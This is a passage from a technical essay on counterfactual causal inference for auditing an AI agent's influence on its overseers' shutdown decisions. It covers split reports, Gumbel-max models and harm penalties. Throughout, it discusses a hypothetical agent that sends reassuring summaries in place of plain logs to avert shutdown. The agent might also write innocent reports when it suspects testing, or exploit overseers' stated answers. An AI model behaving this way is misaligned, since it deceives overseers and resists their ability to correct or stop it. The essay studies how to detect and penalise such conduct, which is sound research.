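The limits described so far apply to experiments that set a variable to one value for everyone, but some experiments can do more. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, credit Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) with a procedure that samples directly from a counterfactual distribution, and note that researchers commonly believe such distributions can't be sampled physically.

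The procedure resembles the earlier test, in which an experimenter records the agent's intention and then overrides it, except that here the experimenter assigns the action at random. On days when the agent meant to send the summary but the experimenter sent the log, the overseers' response is a direct sample from P(H_0 | A=1), the baseline of 0.50.

Direct sampling is more precise than the subtraction the auditor used before. If the agent means to interfere on 200 of 1,000 test days and the experimenter sends the log on all of them, the standard error of the baseline is about 3.5 percentage points, half the earlier figure for a test of the same length. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.43 to 0.57, so it no longer includes the 40 per cent press rate after the summary. Direct sampling also works with more than two actions. If the agent sometimes stays silent, the auditor can estimate one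 baseline for the days when it meant to send the summary and another for the days when it meant to say nothing.

The experimenter can record a software agent's intention by saving its report before anyone receives it, but the saved report must be the one the agent would have sent outside the test. If the agent knows the experimenter might replace its report, it could write a more innocent one, and the auditor would then learn the baseline for days other than the ones being studied.

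### Sending different reports to different recipients

Raghavan and Bareinboim generalise the procedure by letting the experimenter set an action's value separately for each thing it directly influences. The agent still makes its own choice, and the experimenter can change only some of what depends on it. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use the same idea to widen the range of actions available to a learning agent, and stress that the researcher has to specify which of these capabilities a real system has.

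In the shutdown case, a reviewer with authority over the button could receive the plain log while the maintenance software and the rest of the system received the agent's summary. The reviewer's state of mind would then be M_0, and the work would proceed as it does after the summary. The value of the day's work would be a direct sample of Y_{1, M_0}. In the example with hard and easy days, repeating this experiment would give an average of 7.8, the true score, even though nobody recorded which days were hard.

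The split report also shows both what the reviewer decides after seeing the log and what effects the summary has elsewhere on the same day. For instance, if the summary leads the maintenance software to skip urgent repairs, the auditor can count how often the reviewer would have pressed on those days.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) offers a way to describe such an experiment without counterfactuals, and makes questions about causal paths testable in future randomised trials. The designer would treat the report to the reviewer and the report to the rest of the system as separate actions, so sending the log to one and the summary to the other would be an ordinary intervention. The approach stays closely tied to nested counterfactuals except where there is a recanting witness.

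The reviewer must not find out what the rest of the system received. If she reads about five failures in the log and sees that the software has ordered no repairs, her decision is no longer the one she would have made if the agent had sent everyone the log, and the machinery is again a recanting witness.

Avin and colleagues' result helps explain why the split report works where it does. They show that every path-specific effect their condition allows is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the original cause. When the cause is the agent's report, a designer can cut those arrows by choosing what each recipient reads. With a recanting witness, the designer would have to split something further along, such as the machinery, which has only one condition each morning.

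### Which questions a single episode can answer

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can physically draw samples from it. The basic constraint is that each mechanism acts only once in an episode. The machinery goes through one night, and the reviewer decides once. To check whether a distribution is realizable, we list every variable in the question and everything that influences it, and note which settings of the agent's conduct each one depends on. If an experimenter can send a separate value along every arrow, the distribution is realizable exactly when no variable appears in the list in two different versions.

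| Question | Versions needed in one episode | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Would the log have led to a press when the agent meant to send the summary? | The agent's intention and H_0 | Yes, by recording the intention |
| How does the work go with the summary in the system and the reviewer's mind as after the log? | M_0 and Y_{1, M_0} | Yes, by splitting the report |
| The same question, if the reviewer can see the machinery | S_0 and S_1 | No |
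| Did the summary reverse the decision? | H_0 and H_1 | No |

No experiment can answer the reversal question, because the reviewer would have to decide twice from the same starting state. Splitting the report between recipients doesn't help, because both versions would have to go to the same person. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) presents a method for choosing the most useful experiments for their cost. It lists the joint distribution of two such outcomes among the candidates but labels it an assumption, because no trial can measure it.

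If the overseer is a computer program, an experimenter can save its state, give it the log, then restore the saved state and give it the summary with the same random numbers. This shows what the program decides in each case, but not what any person it stands in for would have decided.

Realizable experiments can still help with questions they don't settle. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) extends identification theory to cases where such data are available, and includes bounds on quantities that remain unidentified. In the shutdown case, an experimenter could sort the days by the repairs the software orders after reading the summary, as with the morning questionnaire, to narrow the range of possible values for the share of reversed decisions.

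### Asking the overseers beforehand

An experimenter can also ask the overseers in the morning what they would do after each kind of report. Each overseer's answers would give a pair of intended decisions for the same person on the same day, which no record of actual decisions can provide.

People don't always do what they say they will, so the experimenter has to check their answers. Suppose the members of one group say they would press after a report like the log and hold back after one like the summary. In a randomised test, 90 per cent of those who receive the log press, and 90 per cent of those who receive the summary hold back. Then between 80 and 90 per cent of the group would do what they said in both cases, and for them the summary would prevent a press. The range is this narrow because the answers predict both decisions well.

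The overseers can describe their response to the log much more reliably than their response to the summary. They can say whether they would press if the report listed five failures. But asking whether they would press if the report made five failures sound trivial reveals the trick, and people who know about it would respond differently from people who don't. Their answers are therefore better evidence about H_0 than about how H_0 and H_1 are related.

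Asking can also change the decision. An overseer who has said she would press after five failures may feel bound to do so, or may start counting failures she would otherwise have skimmed. The experiment would then measure the decisions of overseers who had been asked, which could differ from the baseline for those who had not. An experimenter can test for this by asking on randomly chosen days and, for each report, comparing the press rate on those days with the rate on other days. If asking raises the press rate after the log from 0.40 to 0.55, the experimenter can't use the answers to infer what overseers would do on an ordinary day. If the rates match, asking may still have changed individual decisions in ways that cancel out. The experimenter also has to hide the answers from the agent, which could otherwise use them to find the days when its summary would change the decision.

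### A comparison with doing nothing

AI safety researcher Max Harms has proposed a measure of corrigibility that doesn't involve questions about particular decisions. It compares the distribution of values that the agent's principal, the person it serves, would have under the agent's actual policy with the distribution under a null policy, where the agent does nothing. The agent's score is how much it increases the principal's power, multiplied by the similarity of the two distributions. Like a rate penalty, this comparison is interventional and misses changes that cancel out, such as making some cautious principals reckless and an equal number of reckless ones cautious.

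Over a long period, the null policy is also a strange baseline, because people would probably replace an agent that never did anything. If the replacement changed their values, the real agent would have a reason to make the same changes. The measure also discourages an agent from teaching its principal the history of philosophy, which might change his values in ways he would welcome. And it can stop the agent from protecting him against manipulation by others, because that manipulation would have succeeded if the agent had done nothing.

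To address some of these problems, Harms imagines that the agent tosses a quantum coin every minute and, with a probability of 1 in 10^30, takes no action for that minute. The baseline is then what the principal's values would be if the agent froze. Nobody would replace an agent over a lost minute, and an agent that had built a fortress at its principal's request to protect him would not have to undo it. The freeze resembles the three-sided die in Taylor's design, since it depends on nothing else and practically never happens. At such a low probability the agent has to rely entirely on its model of the principal, whereas a coin that came up once in a thousand minutes would give it real experimental data.

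The freeze measures the effect of what the agent does now, given everything it has already done, but does not show what the overseers would have thought if the agent had never influenced them. Suppose the agent sends 200 reassuring messages, and each lowers the chance that the overseers want to stop it by 0.001, so the chance falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Harms gives exp(−D) as an example of a similarity function, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a single message caused the whole change, the similarity would fall by about 0.09. The falls for the 200 separate messages add up to only about 0.0005.

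The freeze also makes silence the baseline, because an agent that freezes when its daily report is due sends neither the log nor the summary. If overseers who receive no report press on 20 per cent of days, the reassuring summary appears to have no effect, while the honest log appears to raise the press rate by 20 percentage points. An agent trying to stay close to this baseline would prefer the summary.

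Harms says his measure of value change is inadequate, and he has since warned that the whole formalism is seriously flawed. Even when he proposed it, he thought developers would do better to train an agent on carefully selected examples of corrigible behaviour than on an approximation of his formula.

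## Gumbel-max models as a standard choice of overseer model

No experiment shows what the same person would decide after each of two reports, so an analyst who needs a single answer has to assume how the two decisions are related. For decisions with more than two options, a common assumption is the Gumbel-max model. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposed it for counterfactual questions, and *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes it as widely used in models of sequential decisions. The Gumbel-max model requires only the probability of each option, which an experiment can supply.

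Overseers may well have options short of shutdown. Suppose they can press the button, pause the agent while they look into its work, or let it continue. A large randomised experiment gives these probabilities:

| Report | Press | Pause | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log (default action) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Summary (interference) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

On one day of the experiment, the agent sent the summary and the overseers let it continue. Would they have pressed the button if they had read the log?

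### A random score for each option

The Gumbel-max model treats a decision as a contest between the options:

1. Each option receives a random score, independent of the others, from the Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right).
2. The model adds the natural logarithm of the option's probability under the report that the overseers read.
3. The option with the highest total wins.

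The Gumbel distribution has the special property that each option then wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The scores are the background variables. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst keeps the scores and replaces the probabilities with those for the other report. Here is one possible day:

| Option | Score | Total after the summary | Total after the log |
|---|---|---|---|
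| Press | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.31 |
| Pause | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| Continue | 0.50 | −0.19 | −1.11 |

Continuing wins after the summary, but pressing would have won after the log. On another day the scores might be 0.10, 0.30 and 1.60, and continuing would win after either report.

An auditor knows which option won but never sees the scores. The simplest way to use that knowledge is to draw many sets of scores, keep only those in which continuing wins after the summary, and rerun the contest on them with the log's probabilities. Pressing wins in about 46 per cent of these reruns. Oberst and Sontag also describe a faster method, which draws the winning total first and then the other totals from below it.

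### Counterfactual stability

Many other mechanisms reproduce the same probabilities, and some imply strange counterfactuals. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, each of four outcomes has a segment of a line as long as its probability, and a random point on the line selects the outcome. The probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under an alternative action. If outcome 2 occurred and the segments are in numerical order, the same point would have selected outcome 3 under the alternative action, even though the alternative leaves outcome 2 as likely as before and makes outcome 3 less likely. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places, the counterfactual outcome becomes 4, and no data could show which order is right.

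Oberst and Sontag rule out the first answer with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of option i in the actual situation and p′_i its probability in the hypothetical one. If i occurred and

p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j

then j cannot be the counterfactual outcome. In other words, a decision can change only to an option whose probability grows by a larger factor. The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition because the scores stay fixed, so option j can overtake option i only if the logarithm of its probability rises by more.

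With two options, stability implies monotonicity in whichever direction the press rate moves. A Gumbel-max model therefore gives the same answers as the monotone model for the interfered days in the 1,000 days of records.

If two reports lead to the same probabilities, a Gumbel-max model gives every option the same total after both, so it implies that no decision changes. The garbled summary from the earlier example reverses 42 decisions in every hundred, but its reversal penalty under this model is zero. An agent could therefore replace its overseers' judgement with noise that produces each decision at the same rate, and receive no penalty.

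### Checking a treatment policy in simulated patients

Oberst and Sontag developed the model to help doctors check treatment policies that a computer has learned from past cases. Their experiment used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracked four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and patients could receive antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation. One patient in five had diabetes, which made glucose fluctuate more. A patient died if three vital signs were abnormal at once, and went home if all four were normal and treatment had stopped. The reward was 1 for a discharge, −1 for a death and 0 if neither happened within 20 steps.

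The researchers generated 1,000 patient histories with a good policy that had access to every variable but acted at random one time in twenty. They then hid glucose and diabetes, used the histories to estimate the probabilities of what happens next, and learned a new policy from those estimates. Across 100 repetitions, the original policy earned an average reward of 0.31. The new policy earned 0.81 when simulated with the estimated probabilities, but its actual average was −0.27.

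In the main analysis, counterfactual histories gave about as optimistic an estimate of the average outcome as ordinary simulation did, because both relied on the same faulty probabilities. But the counterfactual histories helped the researchers choose which patients to examine. For each patient, the researchers drew five counterfactual histories under the new policy and compared the most common outcome with the real one. In about 10 per cent of cases, the patient had died but the most common counterfactual outcome was discharge. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. All five counterfactual histories ended in a quick discharge because the model did not include glucose, and in it patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops. A doctor could spot this mistake by reading the patient's chart.

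The counterfactuals were useful here because someone could see that they were wrong. The experiment did not test whether the Gumbel-max model correctly pairs each patient's actual and hypothetical outcomes. Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020) did not test this either in their later work on the same simulator, *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, which used Gumbel-max counterfactuals to adapt a policy to a new group of patients with little data. They judged the method by how well the adapted policy treated patients, whereas an interference penalty depends on the counterfactual itself.

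### Five models of the same experiment

For the overseers who let the agent continue, the experiment alone is consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. Overseers let the agent continue on half of all days after the summary and press the button on half of all days after the log, and these two sets of days could overlap completely, partly or not at all.

Stability narrows the range. Moving from the summary to the log multiplies the probability of pressing by 2.5, of pausing by 1 and of continuing by 0.4. Under stability, overseers who pressed after the summary would therefore also have pressed after the log, those who paused would have paused or pressed, and those who continued could have done anything. In every 100 days, 20 presses stay presses, and the 20 days on which overseers would continue after the log all come from the 50 on which they continued after the summary. Let n be the number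 of days on which overseers paused but would have pressed after the log. To match the rates, there must be 30 − n days on which they continued but would have pressed, and n on which they continued but would have paused. Since n can be anything from 0 to 30, the answer, (30 − n)/50, lies between 0 and 0.60.

The Gumbel-max model determines n. Under this model, the overseer pauses after both reports only if pausing beats each alternative under the report that makes that alternative more likely relative to pausing. After the log, pressing is 5/3 times as likely as pausing, and after the summary, continuing is 5/3 times as likely as pausing. The overseer therefore pauses after both reports with probability 1/(1 + 5/3 + 5/3) = 3/13, or on 23.1 days in 100. So n is 6.9, and the answer is 23.1/50 = 0.46.

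The table gives the full joint distribution, in days per hundred, for the Gumbel-max model and four others:

| After the summary | After the log | Gumbel-max | Independent | Fewest changes | Ordered | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Press | Pause | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Continue | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pause | Press | 6.9 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
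| Pause | Pause | 23.1 | 9 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Pause | Continue | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Press | 23.1 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Continue | Pause | 6.9 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Continue | Continue | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Every column gives 50 presses, 30 pauses and 20 continuations after the log, and 20, 30 and 50 after the summary. The answers for the day in question are:

| Assumption | Probability that the log would have led to a press | Share of decisions that change |
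|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Counterfactual stability | 0 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Independent decisions | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Fewest changes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ordered options | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reversed order | 1 | 0.70 |

A model that assumes independence violates stability, because some overseers who pressed after the summary would have paused or continued after the log. Its answer for a single day is still within the range that stable models give, so an auditor can't tell from that answer alone whether a model is stable.

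With two options, the model with the fewest changes also gave the lowest probability that the summary had averted a press. With three options, it gives the highest probability that stability allows, so a designer who assumes as few changes as possible in order to be lenient would be harsh on the agent.

### Does pausing lie between continuing and pressing?

In all the stable models, 60 per cent of the overseers who continued would have intervened after reading the log. The models differ only in whether these overseers would have pressed or paused. In the model with the fewest changes, the summary moves 30 people in a hundred from pressing to continuing and doesn't change what anyone else does. In the ordered model, it moves 30 from pressing to pausing and another 30 from pausing to continuing.

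The ordered model assumes a single background variable, which we can think of as how worried the overseers are compared with other days. After the summary, they press on the 20 per cent of days when they are most worried, pause on the next 30 per cent and continue on the rest. After the log, they press on the 50 per cent of days when they are most worried. If they continued after the summary, the day was in the half when they are least worried, so they would not have pressed after the log.

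Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, recommend Gumbel-max for options with no natural order and a model of this ordered kind for options that have one. They tested the effect of choosing the wrong type on simulated data with known counterfactuals. They measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In one test with ordered outcomes, Gumbel-max had an average counterfactual error of 0.23, against 0.07 for the ordered model.

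More data did not solve the problem. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,000, the error in the fitted probabilities fell from 0.144 to 0.056, but the Gumbel-max model's counterfactual error fell only from 0.254 to 0.207. Giving the model the true probabilities barely helped either. An analyst who checked only the model's fit would have seen steady improvement. The opposite mistake, forcing an order on unordered options, was easier to notice because it raised the error in the fitted probabilities from 0.030 to 0.184.

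If continuing, pausing and pressing express rising degrees of worry, this advice favours an answer of 0 over 0.46. But overseers might pause because they are confused rather than moderately worried, and a confused overseer need not fall between a calm one and an alarmed one. Besides a clear order of actions, the ordered model assumes that whichever of two overseers is more worried after the summary would also be more worried after the log. An overseer who distrusts good news could break this pattern.

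Lally and colleagues criticise Gumbel-max for another reason. In their example, a system could have moved to any of three states and moved to the second. In the hypothetical situation, the second state is impossible, and the first and third have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, making the third state more likely because it did not occur when it could have. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable and propose a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity, which requires that observing an outcome must not make it less likely in the hypothetical situation, and that failing to observe a possible outcome must not make it more likely.

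Adding this condition to stability narrows the overseers' answer from between 0 and 0.60 to between 0.30 and 0.50. The upper limit is the press rate for all days, 0.50. For the lower limit, stability requires 60 per cent of those who continued to pause or press after the log. At most 30 per cent of them may pause, which is the pause rate for all days, so at least 30 per cent must press. The Gumbel-max answer of 0.46 is still allowed, but the ordered model and the model with the fewest changes are ruled out.

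For overseers, though, the new condition, counterfactual monotonicity, can be the less reasonable one. If pausing is a middle option, those who continued after the summary are the least worried, and they should be more likely than an average overseer to pause if shown the log. In the ordered model, 60 per cent of them would pause, against 30 per cent of all overseers. Counterfactual monotonicity rules this out, so adopting it means assuming that the options are not ordered in this way.

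### Can psychology or second opinions settle the choice?

Oberst and Sontag note that the Gumbel-max mechanism came from research on discrete choice, where it describes people who pick the option they value most. The probabilities represent what an option offers to people in general, and the random score covers whatever else affects a particular person's choice. This is a plausible account of how an overseer decides whether to press, pause or continue.

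But researchers who use the model to predict how often people choose each option don't need to know whether a person's scores would change if they had read something else. The counterfactual use assumes that every score would stay the same. Some influences on the scores probably would, such as the overseer's mood that morning. Others arise during reading, such as a line that catches the overseer's eye or a question from a colleague, and these might have been different with a different report. If all the scores were drawn afresh after the log, the two decisions would be independent. The answer for the single day would rise only from 0.46 to 0.50, but the share of changed decisions would nearly double, from 0.37 to 0.71. A designer therefore needs to know how much of an overseer's judgement is settled before the report arrives, especially if the design includes a reversal penalty.

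The model also draws the scores for different options independently. An overseer who is on edge might lean more towards both pressing and pausing, which would link the two scores. Models that link the scores differently can produce the same probabilities after each report but different counterfactual answers.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, found a setting in which data can test stability for human judgements. They ask what a second expert would have said about a case that only one expert has seen. If experts don't communicate, the second expert's opinion is the same whether or not the first gave one, so researchers can check predictions by asking both. For example, suppose the second expert favours "cat" over "dog" more strongly than the first does for pictures of a certain kind. If the first says "cat" and the second says "dog"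 about one of these pictures, the pair violates stability.

The researchers used pictures that many people had labelled, and left out those on which everyone agreed. Among 114 people and 1,257 training pictures, they found 352 violations. They then sorted the people into fifteen groups, seven of them containing only one person, and let each group share one set of Gumbel scores. The table shows how often three methods correctly predicted the second opinion on 303 new pictures:

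| Method | All pairs | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max with groups | 66.8% | 79.9% | 45.1% |
| Picture only | 48.9% | 51.3% | 45.1% |
| Picture and first opinion, without a causal model | 62.0% | 66.0% | 55.2% |

Shared scores therefore predicted judgements well within a group, but the model did worse than the non-causal method across groups, where it ignores the first opinion. Among these studies, this is the best support for using Gumbel-max with people, but it concerns two people judging the same picture, whereas the shutdown question concerns one person reading two different reports. An auditor could give the log to one overseer and the summary to a colleague and look for violations, such as a pause after the log when the colleague pressed after the summary. A violation would show that the two people don't share one set of scores. But with or without violations,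 the test wouldn't show whether either person would keep the same scores after reading the other report.

### Separating the tested part from the chosen part

The data cannot determine this choice, but a designer can at least make it visible. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that structural equations tend to hide it. In his example, a randomised trial gives patients a dose between 0 and 10. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5 for health, 2.8 below the average of 7.8 for that dose. The average for a dose of 6 is 9.7. The usual equation adds her personal deviation to the average for whichever dose she takes, so with a dose of 6 she would have scored 6.9. Another equation reverses the deviation's sign for doses above 5, so she would have scored 12.6. Both models predict the same results for every trial.

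De Lara notes that changing the coefficients in the usual equation alters the model's predictions for trials but keeps patients in the same rank order, so an analyst can easily think the counterfactual assumption has changed when it hasn't. His alternative, a canonical representation, replaces the equations with two separate components. One gives the distribution of the outcome under each action, which experiments can usually test. The other specifies how the same individual's outcomes under different actions are related. He proves that models in this form can give the same observational, interventional and counterfactual answers as structural causal models with independent background variables.

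For our overseers, the tested component is the table of probabilities for the two reports. We can write the chosen component as two percentiles for each day, one for how worried the overseers would be after the log and one for how worried they would be after the summary. If the percentiles are always equal, we get the ordered model and the answer is 0. If they are unrelated, the answer is 0.50. If they are always reversed, so that the overseers would be most worried after one report on the days they would be least worried after the other, the answer is 1. When a new experiment revises the press rate, the designer updates the table but keeps the relation between the percentiles, which a critic can dispute without disputing the experiment.

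De Lara calls the counterfactual choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". This is true only relative to the variables the auditor records. Recording another variable moves part of the relation between the two decisions into the tested component, as when the morning questionnaire ruled out the independent model in the earlier example. The choice also need not be arbitrary in the everyday sense, since someone who knows the overseers may have good reasons to expect their order of worry to stay the same.

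### Conditions that leave only one answer

A different line of research looks for conditions under which all models that fit the data give the same counterfactual answers. Chen and Du base their results on what they call exogenous isomorphism, which holds between two models if relabelling the values of each background variable, one for one, turns one model into the other. For example, one model might represent an overseer's tiredness in hours of lost sleep and the other on a scale from 0 to 100. If each value on one scale corresponds to exactly one value on the other, with the same probability and the same effects, the models give the same answer to every counterfactual question. The analyst therefore doesn't have to find out what the background variables really are.

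Chen and Du show that this condition can hold for triangular monotonic models. In a triangular model, the variables have a fixed causal order, and each depends only on earlier ones and its own background variable. In a monotonic model, each variable either always rises or always falls as its background variable increases. Suppose the overseers again record a concern score and press at 60 or above. They scored 55 after the summary, a score they exceed on 30 per cent of days with a summary. If they score higher than 66 on 30 per cent of days with a log, a monotonic model implies that they would have scored 66 after the log and pressed. This assumption is weaker than the earlier one, that the summary lowers every score by exactly 10 points, because the drop can differ between days. But it still requires that the days rank in the same order of concern with the summary as they would with the log.

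Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, drop the requirement of a fixed direction. In the physical systems they have in mind, the same small disturbance can push an object one way or the other depending on how it is being touched. Similarly, an overseer's scepticism might raise concern after a reassuring summary and lower it after a candid log. Tan and colleagues replace monotonicity with two conditions. First, once the earlier variables are known, each value of a variable corresponds to exactly one value of its background variable. Second, the relabelling between any two models that fit the data is the same in every context.

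They show that the first condition is not enough. In one model Y equals a background variable U, and in another Y equals U when X is positive and −U when X is negative. If U follows a bell curve centred on zero, the two models produce identical data. For someone observed with X = 1 and Y = y, changing X to −1 gives y in the first model and −y in the second.

The second condition excludes such pairs, and Tan and colleagues prove that, given the first condition, it is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism. It therefore assumes most of what an auditor needs to find out. Any model with a continuous background variable has a rival that fits equally well, because an analyst can reverse the percentiles of that variable in one context but not in another. Suppose the overseers score higher than 48 on 70 per cent of days with a log. The rival model then implies that those who scored 55 after the summary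 would have scored 48 after the log and not pressed. To exclude this model, the designer has to decide beforehand that scepticism never reverses the order of concern, or that it always does. De Lara puts this same choice in a separate component.

Tan and colleagues tested a program built on their conditions. On simulated data in which the direction changed at a threshold, its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotonic model. In such tests the researchers know the true mechanism, and in a physics simulator they can rerun the same episode with a different action. They can do neither with a human overseer, so nobody could check whether the program had learned the right direction.

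The first condition is also hard to believe about people. For a choice between pressing, pausing and continuing, it requires the background variable to have exactly three values, one for each decision. Their probabilities cannot depend on the report, so the log and the summary would have to produce the same three rates, perhaps in a different order. They happen to do so in our example, where the rates for pressing, pausing and continuing are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the log and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after the summary. The only model that satisfies the condition here is the reversed one, which implies that everyone who continued would have pressed. If the press rate after the log were 0.49 and the pause rate 0.31, no model would satisfy the condition.

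A graded concern score avoids this difficulty but raises another. The condition implies that the overseers' score after the summary reveals everything about their state that would affect their score after the log. But two overseers can both write 55 for different reasons. One might trust the agent but have noticed a gap in the summary, while the other distrusts the agent but found nothing wrong. A log with five failures would confirm the first overseer's suspicion about the gap, and might reassure the second that the agent reports its failures honestly. A single number cannot distinguish the two, and it leaves out more when people deliberate carefully, because they have more reasons. Like monotonicity, the condition is more plausible for an overseer who only counts failures.

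## Counterfactual harm and the choice of a penalty when models disagree

Experiments don't determine how the overseers' two decisions are related, but a designer must still choose how heavily to penalise the agent. Doctors have a similar problem. A treatment that raises the survival rate may also kill some patients who would have lived without it, and a trial usually doesn't show how many. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a decision rule should count such deaths more heavily than deaths from the disease, and some doubt that the question makes sense.

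### Harm measured against a default

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients recover, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it. In the paper's model, 10 per cent of patients are killed by the second treatment and would have lived without it.

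They define the harm done by an action a, in a context x and with an outcome y, by comparison with a default action ā:

harm(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

U is the utility of the person affected. The formula sums over every outcome y* that the default might have produced for this person, given what actually happened. Each term is how much better off the person would have been, weighted by the probability of y*, or zero if they would have been no better off. The benefit of an action is the same sum with the two utilities swapped.

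Each term has a counterpart in a shutdown decision, though the right-hand column is an inference and not part of the definition:

| Term | In medicine | In a shutdown decision |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | The treatment the doctor gave | The summary |
| Default ā | No treatment | The plain log |
| Context x | Medical history | Facts from before the report, such as the morning questionnaire |
| Outcome y | Recovery or death | The actual decision, H |
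| Y_ā | The same patient's outcome without treatment | The shutdown baseline, H_0 |
| Utility U | The patient's preferences | The value of the decision to the overseers |

Utility is the hardest term to translate, because a press is good on some days and bad on others. For illustration, let U be 1 for a press and 0 for no press. Harm is then the share of presses that the summary averts, and benefit is the share that it provokes. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. On the 200 interfered days that difference is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, whichever model is true:

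| Model | Averted (harm) | Provoked (benefit) | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Independent | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Nobody presses after both reports | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The data determine the last column but not the two before it. An interference penalty requires the sum of those two columns, because an agent that provokes presses also interferes. That sum is the reversed share, which is 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90 depending on the model.

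Richens and colleagues make an agent averse to harm by subtracting λ times the harm from its utility. With λ = 1, the agent accepts a unit of harm only if it brings at least two units of benefit.

### Objectives that ignore the alternative

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores only the context, the action and the actual outcome. Ordinary reward functions are factual, including those trained on human feedback. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. The harm-penalised agent never takes such an action. But for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions will lead an agent that maximises it to take strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains after the change. This theorem requires a default action and two others, and the best outcome of each must be better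 than the worst outcome of the others.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can send its overseers the log or either of two summaries, which are equally useful and lead the overseers to press the shutdown button equally often. In one world the first summary reverses 10 per cent of their decisions and the second reverses 50 per cent. In another world these figures are swapped. Records from the two worlds look the same, so a factual objective ranks the summaries the same way in both. It therefore either ranks the worse summary higher in one world or ranks the two equally in both.

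However, an agent with a harm penalty avoids this mistake only if it knows which world it is in, and Richens and colleagues assume that it knows the structural causal model. With only records, it would be no better able to avoid the mistake than the factual agent. The theorem also proves only that a bad change exists, not that one is likely. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm.

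General caution about bad outcomes is no substitute for an aversion to causing harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that dislikes variance never makes the trade, however strong or weak its dislike. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because it treats market fluctuations as its own doing. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade. Similarly, an agent penalized whenever its overseers miss a danger is penalized for dangers they would have missed anyway, as well as for those it caused them to miss.

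Richens and colleagues tried their method on the drug aripiprazole, using a model of its effects that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. They measured harm relative to taking no drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose could halve the harm while giving up 0.2 per cent of the effect, or reduce the harm by 90 per cent while giving up 2 per cent.

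These harm figures depend on the trials and on an assumed coupling, in which each patient has the same random deviations at every dose. If some of that variation were drawn separately for each dose, the estimated harm would be higher, but the distribution of results at each dose would stay the same.

### Fewer survivors and a default that came first

Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, considers an old drug that saves 10 per cent of patients and a new one that saves 20 per cent. A Hippocratic utility, named after the principle "first, do no harm", weights each death the new drug causes λ times as heavily as each life it saves, with λ above 1. Let h be the share of patients whom the old drug would save and the new one would not. The new drug's advantage is then 0.10 + (1 − λ)h.

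Trials can only narrow h to between 0 and 0.10. If h is 0, the new drug is better whatever λ is. If the drugs' effects are independent, h is 0.08. A doctor who follows the rule then prescribes the old drug once λ exceeds 2.25, and saves half as many patients as she could.

Defenders of the rule accept this trade deliberately, so Strzalecki offers a separate objection that would hold even if we knew h. Suppose the more effective drug had been discovered first and become the established treatment. The same doctor would then prescribe it, so her choice depends on which drug someone happened to discover first. Strzalecki sees a better case for the rule if the default is no treatment, but he asks what "no treatment" means if an untreated patient would buy the old drug over the counter.

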